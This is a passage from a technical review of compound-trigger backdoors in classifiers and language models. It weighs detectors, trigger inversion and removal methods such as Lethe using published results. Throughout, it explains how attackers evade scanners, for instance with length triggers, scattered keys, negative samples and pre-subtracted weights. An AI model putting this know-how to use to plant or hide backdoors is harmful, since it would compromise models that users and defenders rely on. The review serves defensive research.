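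The results also show that $s$ depends on the model as well as the rewriter. A key survives if the new wording still activates the backdoor, so a compound trigger is less fragile in a model whose backdoor also responds to synonyms of the keys. A direct test would be to train backdoors with one, two and three keys in the same way, paraphrase the same prompts for each, and compare the success rates. It would also need to measure how often synonyms of each key activate the backdoor.

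An attacker can choose a key that a text filter can't delete, such as the length of the input. In *MetaBackdoor*, a length trigger still succeeded 90.5% of the time after ONION's most aggressive filtering. The small drop came from the deletions, which shortened inputs from an average of 100.0 tokens to 89.9 and took some below the required length. But a trigger with several keys can't survive filtering more often than its most fragile key. If it needs both a word and a minimum length, removing the word disables it.

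### Watching the adapter while it reads a prompt

The strongest results for an input check come from *LoRAScan*, whose detector is designed for LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that users download to change a larger model's behaviour. An adapter is attached at many sites in the network, and at each site one set of weights compresses the signal and another expands it. The detector measures the compressed signal for every token in the prompt.

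Its central observation is that a trigger produces a large signal at only a few tokens. At site $m$, let $M_m$ be the largest signal in the prompt and $\bar a_m$ the average over all tokens. The spike score is

$$s_m=M_m\log\left(1+\frac{M_m}{\bar a_m}\right)$$

The score is high when the peak is both large and concentrated. The detector first runs 40 clean prompts and keeps the 5% of sites whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it averages the deviations of these sites' scores from their normal values. If the average passes a fixed threshold, the detector rejects the prompt before the model answers.

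Scattering the keys would not lower this score much if each key produced a full-sized peak. In a 50-token prompt with a normal signal of 1 and peaks of 10, the score is about 22.5 with one peak and 21.2 with two. If the two keys instead shared the signal and each produced a peak of 5, the score would fall to about 8.3. *LoRAScan* doesn't report which happens.

The researchers tested 75 backdoored adapters from *BackdoorLLM*, covering five language models, three kinds of harmful behaviour and five attacks, one of them composite. The detector rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts with a trigger and accepted 96.59% of an equal number of clean prompts. ONION rejected 72.10% of the prompts with a trigger and accepted 94.39% of the clean ones.

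There is no separate result for the composite attack, but the totals set a lower limit on its detection rate. The composite attack accounts for 2,495 of the triggered prompts, or a fifth. The detector missed about 188 triggered prompts across all attacks, so even if all of those were composite, it still rejected about 92% of the composite prompts. In eight of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, it rejected every triggered prompt. ONION missed about 3,480 prompts, which is more than the whole composite set, so its total sets no useful lower limit.

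The same comparison includes ConfGuard, which checks for unusually steady confidence while the model writes its answer. It caught every trigger that made a model refuse harmless requests, including composite ones, with false alarms on 6% to 12% of clean prompts. But it caught no triggers for negative answers in four of the five models. Detection here depended more on the attacker's chosen output than on the number of keys, because a refusal is a stock phrase that a model can write with steady confidence.

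These results may show only that the detector can find simple triggers. The composite backdoors in *BackdoorLLM* may react to one key alone, since their training apparently had no negative samples. The detector still needs a test on backdoors trained with negative samples and with keys in separate parts of the prompt. The test should include prompts with only one key. If a single key causes a spike, the detector could warn an operator before anyone uses the full trigger. If it doesn't, the model must combine the keys before a spike appears.

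False alarms would be the main problem in ordinary use. If 100 messages in a million contained the full trigger, the detector would reject about 98 of them at the reported rates, along with about 34,000 harmless messages. The researchers chose a threshold that only about 0.1% of clean prompts would cross if their scores followed a normal distribution, but the detector rejected 3.4% of clean prompts. The forty prompts used for calibration are probably too few to show how extreme ordinary scores can be, so using more might help.

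The detector also needs more access than a text filter. The operator must be able to read the adapter's weights and internal signals, so a company can use the detector on its own model, but someone who only sends prompts to that model can't. The operator must also trust the base model, because the detector doesn't cover backdoors there. *LoRAScan* warns that an attacker could train an adapter to keep its signals smooth, but the paper doesn't test the detector against such an adapter.

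## Finding and removing a compound backdoor in the model

An input check works only once someone sends a prompt. A company that wants to know whether a model is safe before using it has to examine the model itself, usually without knowing the keys or having an example of the trigger. If the company finds or suspects a backdoor, it has to remove it without making the model worse at ordinary tasks.

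### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for an input change that reliably forces one output. Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers, runs this search once for each label $t$. It starts with an arbitrary pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and applies both to clean images $x_i$:

$$x_i'=x_i\,(1-m)+p\,m$$

It then changes $p$ and $m$ in small steps to make the following sum as small as possible:

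$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i'),t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert$$

The first term is small when the model gives label $t$ to the altered images, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. A normal label usually needs a large mask, because the pattern has to outweigh the image's real contents, but a label with a planted trigger needs only a small one. The scanner therefore compares mask sizes across all labels and flags any label whose mask is far smaller than the median, with an anomaly index above 2.

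Neural Cleanse assumes that one small change works on nearly every image. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how much the method depends on that assumption, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse identified 92.5% of the attackers' target labels when all triggered images carried the same pattern, but only 40% when each image had its own. Even with a shared pattern, about half of the labels it flagged were not targets.

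A compound trigger can satisfy the assumption. If the keys are two small patches, one mask can cover both, and together they are still a small change. The search has difficulty if the keys are large, if they belong to different channels such as an image and a question, or if no single key produces a signal that the search can follow.

### Searching for two keys at once

Words make the search harder, because a scanner can't turn one word into another in small steps as it can with the colour of a pixel. Suppose that it has 30,000 candidate words. There are 30,000 possible one-word triggers, but the number of pairs is

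$$\frac{30{,}000\times 29{,}999}{2}=449{,}985{,}000$$

The table gives the time needed to try every combination on 20 messages each, at a speed of 1,000 messages per second.

| Keys | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | about 450 million | 104 days |
| 3 | about 4.5 trillion | about 2,850 years |

If each key counts only in its own part of the prompt, the number of pairs doubles to about 900 million.

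A cheaper search improves one key at a time. It holds the second word fixed, tries every first word, keeps the best one and then does the same for the second word. Each round takes 60,000 trials instead of 450 million. But the search can recognise key A only if A raises the rate of the target answer while B is still missing, so the signal it follows is

$$\text{FTR}_A-\text{rate for an unrelated word}$$

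In the worked example with customer messages, key A alone produced the target answer 30% of the time, compared with about 2% in a clean model. The search would probably find A in its first pass and then B, which raises the rate to 98%. It would have no such signal to follow in the LLaMA-7B backdoor that Huang and colleagues trained with 3% positive samples, because that model's FTRs were no higher than a clean model's. Nearly every wrong guess would look the same, even if it contained some of the keys.

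A weak signal can also be hard to detect among 30,000 candidate words. With 840 test messages and a normal rate of 2%, the highest-scoring harmless word would be about two percentage points above average by chance. Some words also change the answer because of their meaning, as "wonderful" might in a classifier that detects praise.

The negative samples that prevent accidental activation therefore probably also hide the keys from this kind of search, which would make a leaky backdoor easier to find. This is an inference, which researchers could test by planting backdoors that differ only in their negative samples and running the same scanner on all of them. The effect may be smaller than one would expect from the FTR, because one key might raise the target's probability without changing the final answer, and a scanner with full access to the model could detect that increase.

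The table's numbers also overstate the problem, because a tester can put many words in one message. If the tester divides the 30,000 words into 150 groups of 200 and puts every two groups together in a 400-word message, 11,175 messages cover every possible pair of words. If two words are enough anywhere in the text, a message that contains both should activate the backdoor, and the tester can then delete words to find the keys. This too is a calculation rather than a tested method, and it would fail if hundreds of unrelated words masked the effect of the keys or produced the target answer by themselves.

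### Triggers made from ordinary image features

*Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that compound triggers escape model scanners. The keys in this attack are features the model already recognises. For example, a face-recognition model identifies two particular people correctly when they appear separately, but reports a third person when both are in the picture. An object detector reports a traffic light when a person holds an umbrella overhead, and a news classifier labels a text "business" when it moves from world news to sport.

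For most tasks, the researchers made the positive samples by joining examples of the two categories. Joining pictures leaves a visible seam, which the model could learn instead of the combination, so they added "mixed" samples, which join two examples of the same category and keep its label. Ordinary pictures of each category served as negative samples with one key and required no extra work from the attacker.

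The table shows the results for all seven tasks. The last three rows give mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for how well a detector finds and labels objects.

| Task | Clean model | Backdoored model, ordinary inputs | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% |
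| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Object detection (COCO) | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 |
| Object detection (VOC) | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Object detection (ILSVRC) | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 |

The paper's average success rate of 76.5% combines the percentages with the precision scores. The four classification tasks alone average 85.5%. Success fell to 81.7% when the trigger appeared next to a third person's face and to 84.1% when it appeared inside a text on another topic. The face trigger also worked in eight of nine pictures that the researchers had edited by hand.

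This attack suits a dishonest supplier rather than a contributor, because the mixed samples replaced half of the ordinary ones in all four classification tasks, even though positive samples made up only 0.08% of the face data.

The main results don't include a false triggered rate for inputs that pair one key with an unrelated category, such as one of the two people with a stranger. That rate matters because every mixed sample joined two examples of the same category, so the trigger rule "any two different categories" also fits the training data.

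### Why two scanners missed it

Lin and colleagues report that neither of two scanners detected any of their backdoors, but one of the scanners, Neural Cleanse, finished on only two of the seven tasks. Its anomaly index for the object classifiers was 1.26 for the backdoored model and 1.37 for the clean one. For the traffic sign classifiers, it was 1.60 for the backdoored model and 1.57 for the clean one. All four scores were below the detection threshold of 2. On the face model, which has 1,283 labels, the scan was still running after four days.

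The other scanner, ABS, raises the activity of individual neurons to see whether any of them can force an output, then reconstructs a trigger from the suspicious ones. The version available to the researchers ran only on CIFAR-10. Its best reconstructed trigger changed 22% of clean images to the target label in the backdoored model and 24% in the clean one. For an ordinary patch trigger, this figure is often above 90%.

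The researchers attribute both failures to the kind of features in the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small change, but a whole aeroplane and a whole car are as large as the features of any normal class. ABS looks for neurons that a trigger activates far more strongly than ordinary images do, but ordinary images already contain this trigger's features. Neither explanation depends on the number of keys, so a one-key backdoor activated by an ordinary object might also escape detection, and a trigger made of two small patches might be detected.

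Their experiments with the training data fit this explanation. When the model was trained without mixed samples, the CIFAR-10 attack succeeded 98.4% of the time instead of 80.8%, but ABS reconstructed a trigger that worked on every image. The trigger was a straight line because the model had learned the seam. ABS also detected the backdoor when the model was trained without ordinary samples. Evading ABS therefore lowered the attack's success rate by nearly 18 percentage points. The seam result is also the closest available evidence that a backdoor is easier to find when one simple cue can activate it, although the seam was an accident of the training data and not one of the keys.

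Lin and colleagues then built their own detector, which searches combinations directly. It joins random pairs of images, records the model's answers and looks for two categories that both lead unusually often to the same third one. It gave clearly different scores to four clean and six backdoored CIFAR-10 models. CIFAR-10 has ten categories and so only 45 pairs to examine, but the face model has 822,403 pairs, and the researchers could not complete the test on it. The detector also gave low scores when it joined images in a different way from the attacker, so a defender would have to guess the attacker's method or try several.

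### Recognising triggered images by their internal features

Beatrix, the detector that Ma and colleagues designed, doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. It checks whether an image's internal features fit the label that the model gives it. From a small set of clean images, it learns how the features of each class normally vary together. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two features across an image, it calculates

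$$G^{p}_{ij}=\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}^{\,p}\,a_{jk}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

for several values of $p$. Higher values give more weight to strong activations. An image is suspicious if these numbers are far from the median for its predicted class.

Ma and colleagues repeated the composite attack in which the model classifies an image containing both an aeroplane and a car as "bird". Beatrix detected 92.11% of the triggered images and falsely flagged 5% of the clean ones, and "bird" was the only label it marked as suspicious. The model labels a triggered image "bird", as the attacker intended, but its internal features for that image still don't look like those of a bird.

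The Beatrix result partly refutes the claim that composite triggers can't be detected. Neural Cleanse and ABS look for a backdoor before anyone has used it, but Beatrix needs images that contain the trigger, so it can protect a model in use but can't establish that a model is safe to buy. The test also compared triggered images with ordinary photographs, and a picture made of two halves looks unusual whether or not it activates a backdoor. Testing Beatrix on combinations that don't activate the backdoor, such as half a ship and half a horse, would show whether it had detected the backdoor or just the odd picture.

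An attacker can train a model to evade Beatrix, but this makes the model less accurate. Ma and colleagues tried it with backdoors that use a different trigger for every image. On CIFAR-10, as they put more weight on imitating normal features, the detection rate at 5% false alarms fell from 97.6% to 40.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 69.5%, a loss that a buyer would easily notice. They did not try it with the composite attack.

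### Looking for traces in the weights

A defender can also look for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models, which requires no inputs. Walmer and colleagues tested this on their question-answering models by counting how many final-layer weights fell into each range of sizes, then training several simple classifiers on these counts to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The table gives the AUC of the best classifier for each type of trigger, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

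| Trigger | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word and plain patch | 0.54 ± 0.03 |
| Word and optimised patch | 0.60 ± 0.13 |
| Plain patch only | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
| Optimised patch only | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| Question word only | 0.61 ± 0.07 |

The detector was too weak to find any of these backdoors reliably, so its scores can't show whether compound backdoors are harder to find than one-key ones. If the second key hid the backdoor, the one-key models should have scored clearly higher. Instead, the model with only the question word as its trigger scored no higher than the one that needed the word and an optimised patch, and each patch alone scored slightly lower than the same patch with the word. The detector may also have looked in the wrong place, since a network can combine the keys well before its final layer.

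Walmer and colleagues note that the AUC rises with the attack success rate and suggest that more effective backdoors change the weights more. With five groups and such wide margins, this is only a possibility.

### What the TrojAI programme tested

Teams in the TrojAI programme tested detectors on 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, in areas from image classification to reinforcement learning. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. It becomes much less effective on large models. They describe trigger inversion as slower but "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. But they consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's largest language models because there are too many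 possible inputs.

Most of these triggers aren't compound. A model could contain up to four, but each worked independently and had its own source and target class. The text triggers were single words or short phrases, not separate words that all had to appear. Some image triggers worked only in a particular place or colour, but place and colour are properties of a single key.

The "class-conditional" triggers meet the definition. The patch changed the model's answer only on images of one class, and the training data often included the same patch on other classes with correct labels, as negative samples. The class and the patch can each appear without the other, so they are two keys. But this is an easy case for a defender, who already has images of every class and only needs to search for the patch. With ten classes, the defender searches 90 combinations of source and target instead of ten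 targets. Finding these triggers is therefore weak evidence that a defender could find two unknown words.

One finding about language models may also apply only to fixed phrases. In an early round, a model given the first word of its trigger phrase would often complete the rest, because the phrase had appeared so many times in training. This made the triggers very easy to detect. Keys scattered among different sentences don't follow one another in a fixed order, so a model given one key would be less likely to produce the other.

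### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

A model with a compound backdoor might react internally to a single key even if its answers don't change. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that could be used to look for such a reaction. It examines language models with one and eight billion parameters that contain a harmless backdoor. When an English prompt ends with a particular three-word phrase, the model continues in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

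The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity $x$ down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_j h_j\,d_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. To test whether these features controlled the language, they switched them off in triggered prompts and strengthened them in untriggered ones.

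In the middle layers of the larger model, features in the attention and feed-forward components separated triggered prompts from the others perfectly, but switching them off hardly affected the backdoor. Features in the residual stream, the running signal that all the components read and add to, had much more effect. In one run, switching off the selected features reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Strengthening a single feature made the model continue 89% of untriggered prompts in French. For German, the researchers could suppress the backdoor but could not produce its effect without the trigger.

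So a defender who finds a feature that responds to the trigger may not have found the part to remove. The study's method also depends on knowing the trigger. To approximate an audit without this knowledge, Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on text that didn't contain the phrases. These autoencoders still learned features that could change the output language, but the researchers used triggered prompts to select those features. They conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour requires comparisons with triggered text.

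The triggers were fixed phrases, and the main experiments don't test parts of them, so the results don't show how a model represents separate keys. A researcher could use the same method to test this by running prompts with key A, key B, both and neither through a model with a known compound backdoor and looking for features that respond to each key alone. If such features exist, a scanner could use them to search for one key at a time, even when a single key doesn't change the model's answers. If the model represents only the complete combination, the search remains as hard as one that uses only the answers.

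### Why further training may not remove the backdoor

A user who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger can train the model further on clean data. This corrects the backdoor only if the clean data contain examples that the backdoor makes the model get wrong. Suppose again that each key occurs independently in 1% of messages. A set of 16,000 clean messages then contains about 160 with key A, and a model with a backdoor that needs only A gets nearly all of them wrong. On average, fewer than two of the messages contain both keys. A two-key backdoor does not affect the model's answers to the others, so the data contain almost no examples that would correct it.

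If this argument is right, compound backdoors should survive clean training better than one-key backdoors that use equally common words. The evidence is mixed. The three-word SOS backdoor lost more than half its effect in one of three transfers to new data. Chen and colleagues, who developed the Lethe defence, found that CBA was much more resistant. CBA is Huang and colleagues' attack, which puts keys in different parts of the prompt. The table shows its success rate, then the model's clean accuracy, before and after three defences. SST-2 is a set of positive and negative film reviews. NAD trains the backdoored model further to copy the attention patterns of a cleaner one.

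| Model and data | No defence | Further training | NAD | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, Emotion | 74.9% / 94.6% | 22.6% / 94.3% | 11.0% / 94.1% | 3.6% / 95.0% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 100% / 91.6% | 100% / 93.9% | 29.7% / 89.7% | 3.6% / 90.0% |
| Llama-2, Emotion | 100% / 91.3% | 100% / 93.1% | 17.1% / 89.8% | 3.1% / 93.0% |
| Llama-2, SST-2 | 100% / 91.4% | 100% / 94.1% | 12.9% / 85.9% | 6.6% / 93.9% |
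| DeepSeek-R1, Emotion | 100% / 93.0% | 96.2% / 93.4% | 54.9% / 90.8% | 1.2% / 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, SST-2 | 100% / 90.2% | 88.0% / 92.8% | 45.9% / 87.6% | 3.3% / 91.0% |

Further training improved accuracy in most cases but left four of the six backdoors intact or nearly intact. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are inactive on clean data and then retrains it, reduced CBA's success rate in Llama-2 to 14.0% on Emotion. It also lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 78.9%.

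The same further training was far more effective against most other attacks. In Llama-2, it reduced the success rates of four of them from 74–100% to below 9% on both datasets. These attacks change the weights differently from CBA, so the number of keys may not explain the difference. A fair test would plant one-key and two-key backdoors with the same procedure and then train both on the same clean data.

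Further training also partly worked against another compound attack, Hao and colleagues' two-topic conversations. It reduced harmful answers from 65% to 22% in GPT2-XL, from 38% to 18.5% in Llama-2 and from 75% to 55% in DeepSeek-R1. A topic is broader than a word, so ordinary conversations may contain more examples that contradict this backdoor.

### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Lethe leaves the backdoored model untrained and mixes it with a clean one. The defender first takes the original model, from before the untrusted supplier worked on it, and trains it on a small set of clean data, by default 10% of the training set. The defender then combines the two models' weights. In the simplest version, with $t$ between 0 and 1, the result is a weighted average:

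$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=t\,\theta_{\text{clean}}+(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}$$

By default, Lethe mixes the two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The mixture can still perform the ordinary task because both models have learned it, but mixing weakens the backdoor because only one model has learned that. The defender doesn't need an example of the trigger, so the rarity of the complete combination no longer protects the attacker.

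Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The definitions had little effect by themselves. In Llama-2 on the Emotion dataset, they reduced CBA's success rate from 100% to 98.2%, while merging alone reduced it to 12.9% and both together reduced it to 3.1%.

The success rates that remain after removal may be mostly ordinary error. On the Emotion dataset, even Huang and colleagues' clean LLaMA-7B wrongly gave the target label up to 2.97% of the time. The same may be true of the two-topic attack, whose success rate Lethe reduced to between 8% and 16%, because the clean models Hao and colleagues tested gave a harmful answer in 3% to 18% of conversations with both topics. In Llama-2, fine-pruning reduced this attack's success rate to 3.5%, compared with 8% for Lethe, but each figure comes from only 100 conversations.

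An attacker who expects the merging can prepare for it by subtracting a clean model's weights from the backdoored ones. Chen and colleagues tested this version of CBA on Emotion in five models. After Lethe, the attack still succeeded 8.6% to 15.3% of the time, a few times more often than the original attack but far less often than with no defence.

Lethe suits a company that sent its own model and data to an outside firm for training. Someone who downloads a finished model may have neither a trustworthy original nor suitable clean data. The main results don't include the accuracy of the small clean model alone. If that model performs nearly as well as the mixture, the defender could use it and discard the suspect model.

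It is also unclear how strictly the CBA backdoors in these tests required all their keys, because the main results don't include false triggered rates. If some of the models reacted to a single key, their resistance to further training can't be due to the rarity of the full combination.

These researchers knew the keys, so they could measure the attack's success rate after each defence. A company that doesn't know the keys can measure only clean accuracy, which was normal before the repair too. Testing with random words wouldn't help much, because a compound backdoor that survives the repair stays inactive until every key is present. Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that the methods TrojAI explored can reduce the threat from backdoors in general, but that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.
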